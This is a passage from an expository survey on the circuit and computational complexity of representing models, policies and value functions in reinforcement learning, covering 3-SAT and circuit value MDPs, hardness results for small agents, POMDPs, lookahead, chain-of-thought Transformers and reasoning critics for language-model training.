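These results carry over to the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the plain layered network of ReLU units that many reinforcement learning systems use. Feng and Zhong first build small MLPs of fixed depth for the models. In the 3-SAT MDP, for example, if x is the number of true terms in a clause, then ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The network adds these numbers across the clauses, subtracts n − 1 and applies another ReLU. In the three-clause example, the assignment 001 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and 000 gives 2 − 2 = 0.

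If TC0 ≠ NP, no fixed-depth MLP of polynomial size can represent the optimal policy or Q* of the 3-SAT MDP. Such an MLP computes only functions in TC0, so if one represented either, 3-SAT would be in TC0. Constant-depth circuits can rewrite any NP problem as 3-SAT, so all of NP would then be in TC0 too. By the same argument, no such MLP can represent the Q* of the circuit value MDP if TC0 ≠ P.

Feng and Zhong use the same two assumptions for NP MDPs and P MDPs in general. But the standard definition of NP-complete allows polynomial time for rewriting one problem as another, and a TC0 circuit may not be able to do that rewriting. The safe assumption for an arbitrary NP-complete problem is P ≠ NP, and for an arbitrary P-complete problem it is that some problems in P need more than logarithmic memory. These are also standard conjectures, and the difference does not affect 3-SAT or circuit evaluation.

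The results also cover Transformers, the networks behind large language models, if the number of layers is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that uniform TC0 circuits can simulate such Transformers. But trained weights need not be uniform, so ruling out networks with arbitrary weights requires the stronger conjecture that even non-uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve every problem in NP, or in P.

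The table shows what each claim needs. Each row considers a more powerful device.

| Device of polynomial size | Cannot represent the policy or Q* of the 3-SAT MDP | Cannot represent Q* of the circuit value MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | Proved | Proved |
| Fixed-depth network, weights from a simple program | If uniform TC0 ≠ NP | If uniform TC0 ≠ P |
| Fixed-depth network, any weights | If non-uniform TC0 does not contain NP | If non-uniform TC0 does not contain P |
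| Network of any depth | If P/poly does not contain NP | False: a deep network can represent it |

The result in the first row doesn't depend on a conjecture, because both MDPs can encode parity. A formula can describe the running parity of a string, one bit at a time, and the circuit in the circuit value MDP can be a parity circuit.

The last row shows that the two worlds are hard in different ways. Evaluating a circuit takes many steps in sequence, so it becomes feasible if the network has enough layers or the agent can write down intermediate results before acting. If the usual conjectures are right, extra layers do not help with 3-SAT unless the network's size also grows faster than any polynomial.

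### A gap that needs no conjecture

A small change to the 3-SAT MDP gives an unconditional result for the second row of the table. After the agent decides to try, coin tosses rather than the agent set the variables. The clauses can have any length, and the reward for giving up is below 0.5 by less than 2⁻ⁿ. Trying earns, on average, the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so the agent should try exactly when at least half of all assignments satisfy it.

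This question is complete for PP, a class that contains NP. In *Parting Thoughts and Parting Shots*, Allender (2023) recalls his 1999 theorem that no PP-complete problem has uniform TC0 circuits of polynomial size. The rules of the modified world are still in AC0, so the model is simple, but no fixed-depth network of polynomial size can represent the optimal policy or Q* if a simple enough program has to generate its weights.

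Much less is known about networks with arbitrary weights. The closest results Allender describes concern circuits that replace majority gates with gates that check remainders, such as whether the number of ones is divisible by six. Those circuits cannot solve every problem in a class slightly larger than NP. Allender also gives a rule of thumb that if non-uniform circuits can do a task, highly uniform ones very likely can too. He lists several cases in which a uniform construction was found years after a non-uniform one, along with one provable exception. If he is right, the stronger versions of these conjectures are not much more likely to be false than the weaker ones.

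### The assumptions after October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, held that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn). Hundreds of studies relied on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved it. Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist who had doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

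The new algorithms apply directly to the 3-SAT MDP, so an agent can find its best first action faster than the hypothesis allowed. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the result to nondeterministic Turing machines, and so to NP MDPs. A machine that runs for t steps has 2ᵗ possible sequences of choices, but a deterministic program can determine in time 2^(O(t log log t/√log t)) whether any of them succeeds.

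The subexponential 3-SAT algorithm makes no difference to practical agents. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT until there are about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Feng and Zhong's theorems are also unaffected, because they assume only that 3-SAT lies outside TC0, not that the exponential time hypothesis holds. An algorithm that takes superpolynomial time does not show that 3-SAT is in TC0.

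Complexity theorists have fallen back on an older conjecture, Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis (1990). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The hypothesis therefore rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.99), for example. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because they divide the exponent by √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) observes.

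The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, which implies that uniform TC0 and NP differ. The implications do not run the other way, so Feng and Zhong's results could hold even if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also false. Still, a hypothesis that many papers relied on has proved false, which is a reason to keep track of which conjecture each result uses. The results about the circuit value MDP do not depend on the difficulty of 3-SAT.

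Faster algorithms can also help prove that circuits are weak. Williams developed a method that turns an improvement over exhaustive search into a lower bound on circuit size, usually for a problem in a class larger than NP. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) combines this method with the new algorithms to obtain lower bounds for circuits with additional kinds of gate. These algorithms can count satisfying assignments as well as find them. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) proves that at least one of two lower bounds holds, one of which is that some problem in nondeterministic exponential time needs circuits nearly as large as the hardest functions need.

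These results settle neither of the conjectures that Feng and Zhong use. In October, Aaronson (2026, *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*) noted that the 372 results OpenAI had just released did not include a proof that P ≠ NP. They also did not include a proof that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem in nondeterministic exponential time, a far larger class than NP.

### Why the policy is seldom harder than Q*

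An agent that has Q* can find its best action by comparing numbers, as the workshop owner does with the table. Feng and Zhong's Proposition B.1 turns this into a statement about circuits. If states are strings of n bits and the number of actions is polynomial in n, then

π*(s) = the action a for which Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) for every action a′

A policy circuit can run one copy of the Q* circuit for each action in parallel and compare every pair of outputs. In the workshop with twenty machines and 21 actions, this takes 21 copies and 210 comparisons. Comparing two binary numbers takes constant depth, so the policy circuit is only slightly deeper than the Q* circuit and larger by a polynomial factor. The circuit also needs a rule for ties, such as taking the lowest-numbered of the best actions. Feng and Zhong's formula has no such rule and would merge the codes of tied actions, but adding one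 takes only constant depth.

The proposition holds for every world with few enough actions, including those with random transitions. Under it, the policy can be as hard to represent as Q*, as in the 3-SAT MDP, or much easier, as in the circuit value MDP.

The limit on the number of actions is essential. In a one-step version of the 3-SAT puzzle, the agent either names a complete assignment or gives up. It earns 1 for a satisfying assignment, 0.5 for giving up and 0 otherwise. Because there is only one step, Q* equals the reward, which is in AC0. But computing the optimal policy requires deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard. Finding the best action from Q* by comparing all 2ⁿ + 1 actions would take an exponentially large circuit.

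The 3-SAT MDP spreads the same choice over n steps with two actions each. The actions are then easy to compare, but computing Q* now includes searching for a good assignment. Whether the policy or the value function looks harder can therefore depend on how the designer divides a decision into actions. This matters for real machines, because a robot with 20 joints and 10 settings for each has 10²⁰ possible actions at every step.

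### Worlds in which the model is the hardest part

No counterpart of Proposition B.1 connects the model to the policy, and Feng and Zhong give an exception to their order. If a world has complicated dynamics but the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal and Q* is zero everywhere, so the model is the hardest of the three to represent. They say such worlds may not be typical in practice and could count as pathological, and they leave open which worlds follow their order.

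The reply is reasonable for a world without rewards, since an agent there has nothing to gain or lose. But the same thing happens whenever a large part of the state has no effect on the reward, as in Dong and colleagues' example of irrelevant dynamics, and this is common. Suppose the workshop owner sees the machine through a camera that also shows a busy street, and the state is the camera image. The model then has to predict the traffic, pedestrians and weather, while the policy and Q* only have to detect whether the machine is worn.

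A defender of the hierarchy could answer that a sensible model would leave the street out. That deals with irrelevant detail, but it changes the claim to one about the simplest model that is good enough for choosing actions. It also doesn't help when the complicated part of the world affects the reward but not the choice of action. Suppose a drug shortens every patient's illness by one day, so the best policy is to give it to everyone. The course of the illness may be very hard to predict, and because it affects how well each patient does, both the model and Q* would be complicated even though the policy is simple.

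The comparison also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose the circuit value MDP had a single action, a button that evaluates the entire circuit and gives a reward of 1 if the output is 1. The reward function would be P-complete, because it would include the whole calculation that used to take n steps, while the policy would be to press the button. Feng and Zhong's models are simple because each step does only a tiny part of the computation.

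With "simple" meaning AC0 and "hard" meaning P-complete or harder, the examples give almost every combination:

| World | Model | Policy | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT MDP | Simple | Hard | Hard |
| Circuit value MDP | Simple | Simple | Hard |
| 3-SAT in a single step, 2ⁿ + 1 actions | Simple | Hard | Simple |
| Circuit evaluation at the press of a button | Hard | Simple | Hard |
| Hard dynamics, zero reward | Hard | Simple | Simple |

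Only the third row requires more than a polynomial number of actions. Models may often be simpler than policies, but they aren't always, and nobody has measured how often they are across the worlds that agents face. A simpler model is most plausible when the state lists only what matters and each step is short. Board games fit this description, and so do the simulated robots in Feng and Zhong's experiments, where the model was the easiest of the three to approximate. It is much less plausible for an agent that sees the world through a camera and has to predict everything in view.

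## Are there worlds in which no small agent can act well?

An agent that always gives up in the 3-SAT MDP needs no circuit at all and still earns at least half of the best possible reward. Allender, Arora and colleagues, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002), proved something much stronger. If a standard conjecture holds, there are worlds with short descriptions in which every small agent does badly, however deep its circuit and however long its designer worked on it. (The Russell among the five authors is Alexander Russell, not the Stuart Russell who wrote the 2023 paper with Zhu and Huang.)

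These worlds are factored MDPs, in which each state is a list of variables and a compact description gives the rules for each variable. An agent is small if its policy can be written as a circuit whose size is polynomial in the length of that description. This limit is generous, since it allows decision trees and neural networks of that size and any depth, as well as any program that chooses each action in polynomial time.

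### Hard to find or impossible to write down

Theorists already knew that computing an optimal policy from the rules of a factored MDP is intractable, but a short optimal policy might still exist. Allender and colleagues compare this to 3-colouring, which means giving each node of a graph one of three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. A colouring of 1,000 nodes takes about 1,600 bits to write down, but finding one is NP-hard. *The Size of MDP Factored Policies* (Liberatore, 2002) gives the more extreme example of deciding whether a program halts, which is undecidable in general even though the answer for any one program is a single bit.

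The 3-SAT MDP is similar if its designer fixes one formula instead of making it part of the state. The optimal policy is then either to give up or to play a particular list of n bits, and an agent with the right list built in doesn't have to work it out.

More generally, a deterministic world with one start state and a short horizon always has a compact optimal plan. The start state and the actions determine everything that happens, so the agent can follow a fixed list with one action per step. With 50 steps and four actions, the list takes 100 bits, even if the world has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. A world without a good small policy therefore has to put the agent in many situations, either through many start states or through chance.

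Fixed lists of actions are inadequate when outcomes depend on chance. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) illustrates this with a sandcastle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The list "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. An agent that stops digging once it has a moat, or after three attempts, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs only 1.75 times on average. An agent that keeps digging and building until the castle stands is certain to succeed eventually.

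That last plan is tiny, so randomness alone does not require a large agent. Feng and Zhong give another example, a version of the circuit value MDP in which each attempt to evaluate a node fails one time in three. The optimal policy is still in AC0, because the agent can try again, but computing Q* is at least as hard as any problem in P.

### Arthur and Merlin

A small change to the 3-SAT MDP makes small agents fail completely. Suppose the agent cannot give up, and earns 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 otherwise. The best possible reward from any satisfiable formula is 1, so a policy that guarantees even a millionth of the optimum has to find a satisfying assignment. If a small circuit could compute such a policy, we could test whether any formula is satisfiable by running the policy for n steps and checking the resulting assignment. This would put 3-SAT in P/poly, and most theorists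 believe it is not.

Allender and colleagues need only assume that PSPACE is not in P/poly, which is weaker than assuming that NP is not. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. PSPACE contains NP, so if NP is not in P/poly, neither is PSPACE. But PSPACE could be outside P/poly even if NP is inside.

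The satisfying assignment in the 3-SAT world is a short proof that anyone can check. A forced win in a board game has no obvious short proof, because the winner needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. Allender and colleagues therefore use Arthur-Merlin games, in which Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a question is yes. Arthur can toss coins but can only compute for polynomial time. He sends Merlin random challenges, then accepts or rejects based on the replies. Merlin can always convince Arthur if the answer is yes, but if it is no, Arthur almost certainly rejects, whatever Merlin does.

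For 3-colouring, Arthur can repeatedly pick a random edge and ask Merlin for the colours of its two ends. He rejects if the two colours match or if either contradicts an earlier reply. A graph of four nodes, each joined to the other three, has no valid 3-colouring, so Merlin cannot answer questions about all six edges without Arthur catching him. After 50 random questions, the chance that Arthur has not asked about every edge is below 0.07%.

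Merlin could also prove that a graph is 3-colourable by just sending a colouring. The games matter because they work for much harder problems. In two papers published in 1992, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an Arthur-Merlin game with polynomially many rounds.

### Turning the game into a world

Allender and colleagues turn such a game into an MDP by putting the agent in Merlin's place. The state is the complete configuration of Arthur's computation, including the contents of his memory, and the start state contains the question. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Their effect depends on what Arthur is doing:

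- If Arthur is waiting for a message, the action is the next bit that Merlin sends.
- If Arthur is tossing a coin, it comes up heads with probability 1/2 under either action.
- If Arthur is calculating, he carries out one more step under either action.

The agent earns a total of 1 if Arthur accepts and 0 if he rejects, so its expected reward is the probability that it convinces him. The rules have a compact description because each bit of Arthur's next configuration depends on only a few bits of the current one. The reward depends on a single bit that records whether Arthur has accepted.

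By Theorem 1, if PSPACE is not in P/poly, there is a family of such worlds, one for each n. For this family and any two polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimal expected reward. For example, circuits of size n¹⁰⁰ cannot guarantee even 1/n¹⁰⁰ of the optimum.

The proof is by contradiction. Take a problem that is in PSPACE but not in P/poly, and suppose that for every large n a small circuit plays Merlin well enough to earn more than 1/q(n) of the optimum from every start state. We can then build another small circuit that solves the problem. It plays the game many times, simulating Arthur and his coin tosses and using the first circuit for Merlin's replies. It answers yes if Arthur ever accepts and no otherwise.

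Suppose q(n) is 100 and Merlin can convince Arthur of a falsehood in at most one game in a million. If the true answer is yes, the optimal reward is 1, so the small policy convinces Arthur in at least 1% of games. The chance that it fails 2,000 games in a row is at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. If the true answer is no, the chance that Arthur accepts in any of the 2,000 games is at most 0.2%. In general, about n × q(n) games are enough, which is still polynomial.

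The new circuit still needs random coin tosses, but its designer can remove them. Further repetition brings the chance of error on each question below 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are only 2ⁿ questions of length n, at least one sequence of coin tosses must give the right answer to all of them, and the designer can build that sequence into the circuit. The result is an ordinary circuit of polynomial size, which contradicts the assumption that the problem has none.

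### How badly small agents do, and how often

Theorem 1 concerns policies that must do well from every start state, so a small policy might fail from only a few of them. Allender and colleagues partly address this with an earlier result that turns worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. This lets them choose the PSPACE problem so that every small policy does very badly on a non-negligible fraction of the states, though that fraction could still be small.

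Their Theorem 2 rules out policies that come within even an exponential factor of the optimum. It assumes that PSPACE is not contained in AM, the class of problems that Arthur and Merlin can settle in a constant number of rounds. This assumption is stronger than the first, but theorists generally believe it.

The simulation from the first proof no longer works, because Arthur might have to play exponentially many games before the small policy won one. But Merlin can send Arthur the policy's circuit and then prove that the policy wins for enough sequences of coin tosses. Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol for such proofs takes a constant number of rounds. So a small policy within an exponential factor of the optimum would put every PSPACE problem in AM.

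### A world where only perfection is hard

Liberatore independently published a similar result in 2002. The longer version, *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004), describes a world with a single start state, where the puzzle is a randomly generated formula with n variables. The agent first draws random terms, three per clause, until it has (2n)³ clauses. It then declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Coin tosses then set the variables.

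Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random assignment satisfies the formula and 1 if it does not. So if the formula has no satisfying assignment, "satisfiable" earns only 1. If it has at least one, "satisfiable" earns at least 3 − 2⁻ⁿ on average, which is more than 2. The optimal agent must therefore answer correctly for every formula that can come up.

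If this policy had a circuit of polynomial size, NP would be in P/poly. Karp and Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes built on top of NP, would then collapse to its second level, which theorists consider unlikely. Liberatore's theorem also covers agents that are not circuits. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no data structure of polynomial size would let the agent compute its best action in polynomial time, even if a designer had unlimited time to study the world in advance.

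In this world, though, a small agent can do almost as well as the optimal one. With three variables, there are 216 clauses. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 216 with probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. Nearly every formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and an agent that always answers "unsatisfiable" falls short of the optimum by less than one part in ten billion. This tiny agent is almost perfectly rational, even though no small agent in Liberatore's world is perfectly rational. In the worlds of Allender and colleagues, no small agent is even almost perfectly rational. Liberatore acknowledges in the 2004 paper that their result is stronger in that it covers approximately optimal policies.

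Liberatore also proved a kind of converse. If P = PSPACE, every factored MDP with a short horizon has an optimal policy of polynomial size, as long as the policy may use the history as well as the current state. This holds because polynomial memory is enough to compute each action's expected reward. Proving Theorem 1 unconditionally would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE, which nobody has done.

### The two generations of results

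Zhu and colleagues describe their 2023 paper as the first, to their knowledge, to study the circuit complexity of reinforcement learning. But two decades earlier, Allender and colleagues, as well as Liberatore, had applied circuit size to policies, one kind of function an agent has to represent, although they wrote about planning rather than learning. Zhu and colleagues do not mention this earlier work in their related-work section.

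Liberatore's 2004 paper also anticipated part of Feng and Zhong's ordering. If the agent can list the possible outcomes of each action, a small circuit for the value function gives a small circuit for a policy. But under a conjecture about complexity classes above NP, some small policies have value functions that no small circuit can compute.

| Work | Devices | What they cannot represent | Assumption |
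|---|---|---|---|
| Allender and colleagues | Polynomial-size circuits of any depth | Any policy within a polynomial factor of optimal | PSPACE is not in P/poly |
| Liberatore | Polynomial-size circuits of any depth | An exactly optimal policy | NP is not in P/poly |
| Zhu and colleagues | Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | Optimal values | None |
| Feng and Zhong | Fixed-depth neural networks | Optimal values, and in some worlds the optimal policy | TC0 differs from P or from NP |

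The 2002 results already show a gap between the model and the policy, since the world's rules are compact and the policy is not. They also apply to far more powerful agents than the later results do. But they depend on conjectures, whereas Zhu and colleagues proved their lower bounds without any. Feng and Zhong also compare the model, the policy and the value function within the same world, and identify worlds where a very simple device can act optimally but not predict its reward.

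### When part of the state is hidden

The agent sees the full state in all of these worlds. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only an observation, and different states can produce the same observation. An agent that remembers what happened earlier can sometimes tell such states apart, as the workshop owner could when the machine was covered.

Suppose the owner of the covered machine has a very long lease and again sees the takings only at the end. An owner with no memory who follows a fixed rule has to do the same thing every morning. The better choice is to run the machine, which soon wears out and then earns 0.4 a day. An owner who can keep track of a three-day cycle can run the machine for two days and repair it on the third. This earns 1 on the first day and an average of 0.7 on the second, or about 0.57 a day over the cycle. An owner who can see the machine and repairs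 it whenever it is worn earns about 0.67 a day. Keeping track of the cycle therefore recovers more than half of the earnings lost because of the cover.

An agent can store a belief state instead of the whole history. The belief state gives the probability of each hidden state, given everything the agent has done and observed. The best action depends only on the belief state and the number of steps left. The order of the observations can matter, so counting them is not always enough. Suppose that a worn machine rattles on 80% of mornings and a good one on 20%. After the owner has run a good machine for a day, it is still good with probability 0.5. If it rattles the next morning, the probability falls to 0.2. Another day of running halves it to 0.1, and a quiet morning then raises it to 0.31. If the quiet morning had come first and the rattle second, the final probability would have been 0.14.

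Belief states can be very large. If the owner has twenty machines and hears only one combined noise, the belief state may need a probability for each of the 1,048,576 states. The number of belief states the agent might reach can also multiply with each new observation.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies the effect of hidden states in worlds small enough to write out as a table. If the agent sees the state, finding an optimal policy is P-complete, and the policy only has to list an action for each state and step. If part of the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete. According to Liberatore, the paper also proves that optimal policies for such worlds do not always have a polynomial-length description that an agent could use, unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This result does not require worlds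 with exponentially many states.

One response is to limit the agent's memory in advance. A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory states, each of which specifies an action, and the next observation determines which memory state follows. Game theorists use the same device, which they call a finite automaton, to model players in repeated games. The cycle in the covered workshop takes three memory states. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) mentions a well-known test maze by McCallum in which one bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy.

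Limiting an agent's memory makes the search for a good policy easier, but the search is still hard. For POMDPs written out as tables, Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a controller of polynomial size reaches a given level of performance is NP-complete. Lusena and colleagues report the same result for agents with no memory, from earlier work with Allender that includes *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000). Both problems are in NP because a small policy can be written down and its performance checked in polynomial time. Mundhenk's *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) considers a broader class of small policies, for which even checking a policy is PP-complete. Finding the best policy in this class is harder than NP if the usual conjectures hold, though probably still easier than finding the best policy of any size.

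These results about limited memory concern how hard it is to find a good policy, not whether one exists. Like a 3-colouring of a graph, a good controller with a few memory states is short to write down but may be very hard to find. Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be hard. Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the reward of the best memoryless policy. For policies that use the whole history, the same holds unless P = PSPACE. Both are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues point out that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs.

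## What changes when an agent can compute before it acts?

Whether the best policy can be much more complicated than the model depends on how complexity is measured. An agent that stores the rules of its world and a short planning program can work out the best action in any situation. The rules and the program together are a policy, so the best policy is never much longer to write down than the model. It can still be much more complicated by the measures used for the 3-SAT MDP and for the worlds of Allender and colleagues, where no small agent does well.

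### The shortest program for a policy

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. For a policy, K is the length of the shortest program that gives the right action for any state and day, however long it takes to run. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

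The backward calculation that solved the workshop works for any finite MDP whose rules a program can compute exactly. So

K(π*) ≤ K(model) + K(H) + c

where H is the horizon and c is the length of the planner, including a rule for ties. (The formula assumes that each program marks its own end, so that several can be stored in a row.) The same bound holds for Q*. In the workshop with twenty machines, a table of best actions takes about 4.6 million bits for each day. The rules and the planner would fit on a page or two of code.

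No such bound holds in the other direction, as the world with hard dynamics and zero reward shows. The optimal policy's description is therefore never much longer than the model's and can be far shorter, which is nearly the reverse of Feng and Zhong's order. Someone with the model and unlimited time could work out the best policy, so being given it would add no information. When the policy is harder to represent than the model, an agent that has the model lacks only the computation needed to find the policy.

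This is consistent with the theorem that some compact worlds have no good small policy. The planner for such a world is a short program, but it may need exponential time, and the standard way of converting a program into a circuit uses at least one gate per step of the program's run. In an Arthur-Merlin world, the planner needs little memory because it can explore one line of play at a time. But 100 steps with two branches at each give 2¹⁰⁰ lines of play, which would take about 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ lines per second. If the program must choose each action in polynomial time, the theorem applies again.

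### Trading storage for lookahead

An agent can also plan part of the way. It looks k steps ahead with its model and uses a stored Q-function to estimate everything after that. The score of action a in state s is

max [r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(k−1) r(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) + γᵏ Q(sₖ, aₖ)]

where s₀ = s, a₀ = a, and the maximum is over the later actions. Dong and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.5 that this can greatly simplify the stored function in the shift world, where rewards are the binary digits of the state.

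Over k steps, the agent's choices add a k-digit binary number to the digits that end up in places H − k + 1 to H. Exactly one of the 2ᵏ possible action sequences turns all of those digits into 1s, and that sequence is optimal. The stored Q-function therefore only has to give a large bonus to states in which these k digits are all 1. Its graph has 2^(H−k+1) pieces, while the optimal policy's has 2^(H+1). With H = 20 and k = 10, that is 2,048 pieces instead of 2,097,152, but the agent has to compare 1,024 sequences before each action. Each further step of lookahead halves the number of pieces and doubles the number of sequences.

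But the agent doesn't need to try every sequence in this world, because the best action depends only on digit H + 1, and taking action 0 for H steps brings that digit to the front. The agent can simulate those steps with its model and look at the next reward. If that reward is 0, the agent should take action 1. This takes about H uses of the model and no search, so the shift world is hard in the way that circuit evaluation is, not in the way that 3-SAT is.

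The planner BOOTS adds lookahead to a Q-function that another algorithm has already trained. It learns a model from the experience collected during that training and uses it to look ahead only when the agent is tested. In the zigzag world where DQN had failed, adding three steps of lookahead to DQN's Q-function was enough to earn a nearly optimal reward.

Dong and colleagues also tested BOOTS on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, looking four steps ahead. Robot actions are continuous, so the planner samples action sequences instead of trying them all. On the humanoid, BOOTS clearly beat the best previous model-based method. On a four-legged "ant", it improved on its own starting point but stayed far behind that method, and it helped little with simpler bodies. Looking 16 steps ahead worked badly, probably because small errors in the learned model accumulate.

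These 2020 results are weaker evidence about representation than the theorem is. On several other robot tasks, lookahead sped up learning but gave no advantage once the model-free algorithm had trained long enough. In those tasks, lookahead seems to have made up for unfinished training rather than for a network that was too small.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

A language model can do extra computation by writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. A Transformer produces one token, a word or part of a word, in each pass through its layers. One pass through a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0, but each pass can read the tokens from earlier passes, so a model that writes t tokens of reasoning gets t sequential passes.

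A model that computes before it acts can evaluate a circuit one node at a time. For the original five-node circuit in the circuit value MDP, it can write the node values 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, looking up at most two earlier values for each new one. Without these intermediate tokens, it would have to evaluate the whole circuit in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal extended this idea to all Turing machines in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The tokens keep a record of the machine's internal state and the changes to its tape, and each pass works out the next step from that record. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) the problems that some Transformer solves with about t tokens of reasoning. For t at least as large as the input length n, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

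TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

With polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens, Transformers can therefore solve exactly the problems in P. A logarithmic number of tokens may add little, since Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which it would help.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that longer chains make strictly more problems solvable. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens, and any ε > 0, some problem is solvable with about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with about r(n). A coarser version, which separates r from r⁹, follows from the two inclusions above and a classical theorem about Turing machines. The proof sharpens it by padding the inputs with blank symbols. If raising the budget from r to r^(1+ε) never helped, padding would show that the next increase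 doesn't help either, and so on up to r⁹, which contradicts the coarser version.

A language model that writes before it answers can compute the optimal values of the circuit value MDP, even if no single pass can. Polynomially long reasoning isn't enough for the 3-SAT MDP unless P = NP. It also doesn't help in the worlds of Allender and colleagues, because a network of polynomial size that writes polynomially many tokens is still a small agent by their definition. These results concern whether suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

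### Critics that reason first

Researchers can test this theory on real language models by using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The state is the problem and the solution so far, an action adds a token, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The transition rule is simple, since it just appends the new token to the text. It is much harder to compute the value of a partial solution, which is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

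A critic is a network that estimates this probability during training, so the training algorithm can reward steps that raised it and discourage steps that lowered it. The usual critic is a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number after one pass. Many developers have abandoned critics because they require a lot of computation and are unreliable. A popular alternative, GRPO, samples several solutions to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It gives every token in a solution the same credit, including tokens in correct steps before a mistake.

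Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, suspected that one-pass critics fail partly because they cannot represent the values. They start from Zhong's result with Feng that computing optimal values can be P-complete. If one pass can compute only functions in TC0, making the critic larger should help little, while having it write out its reasoning should help more.

That argument skips a step, because Feng and Zhong's theorem is about optimal values, whereas a critic estimates the value of the language model's current policy. The circuit value MDP supplies the missing step. Its optimal policy is in AC0, but computing that policy's value is P-complete, so even a simple policy can have values that are hard to compute.

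To test the prediction, Shan and colleagues froze one language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They trained each size ten times, with different random seeds. The test set contained 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems. The frozen model wrote 16 continuations of each partial solution, and the fraction that ended correctly served as the true value.

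One-pass critics of all sizes had similar errors, which varied sharply from seed to seed. The critics that reasoned first had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell steadily with size and varied much less between seeds.

A reasoning critic receives the problem, the partial solution, and the size and average success rate of the model solving it. It writes about 300 tokens, then gives a score from 0 to 10. In one example, it gave a correct beginning 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1, then lowered the score to 0.1 when the model wrongly dismissed a valid answer. The critic is trained first on examples of reasoning written by GPT-5, then with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 − (r − v)², where v is the critic's estimate and r is the actual outcome, so the critic maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability of success.

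The table compares the two kinds of critic on problems like those in training, on three other problem sets, and on choosing the best of several possible next segments of a solution.

| Test | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, DeepScaleR (as in training) | 0.0666 | 0.0531 |
| Squared error, MATH-500 (easier) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 (harder) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 |
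| Squared error, GPQA (science) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 |
| Picks the best of 2 segments | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Picks the best of 4 segments | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Picks the best of 8 segments | 20.4% | 33.2% |

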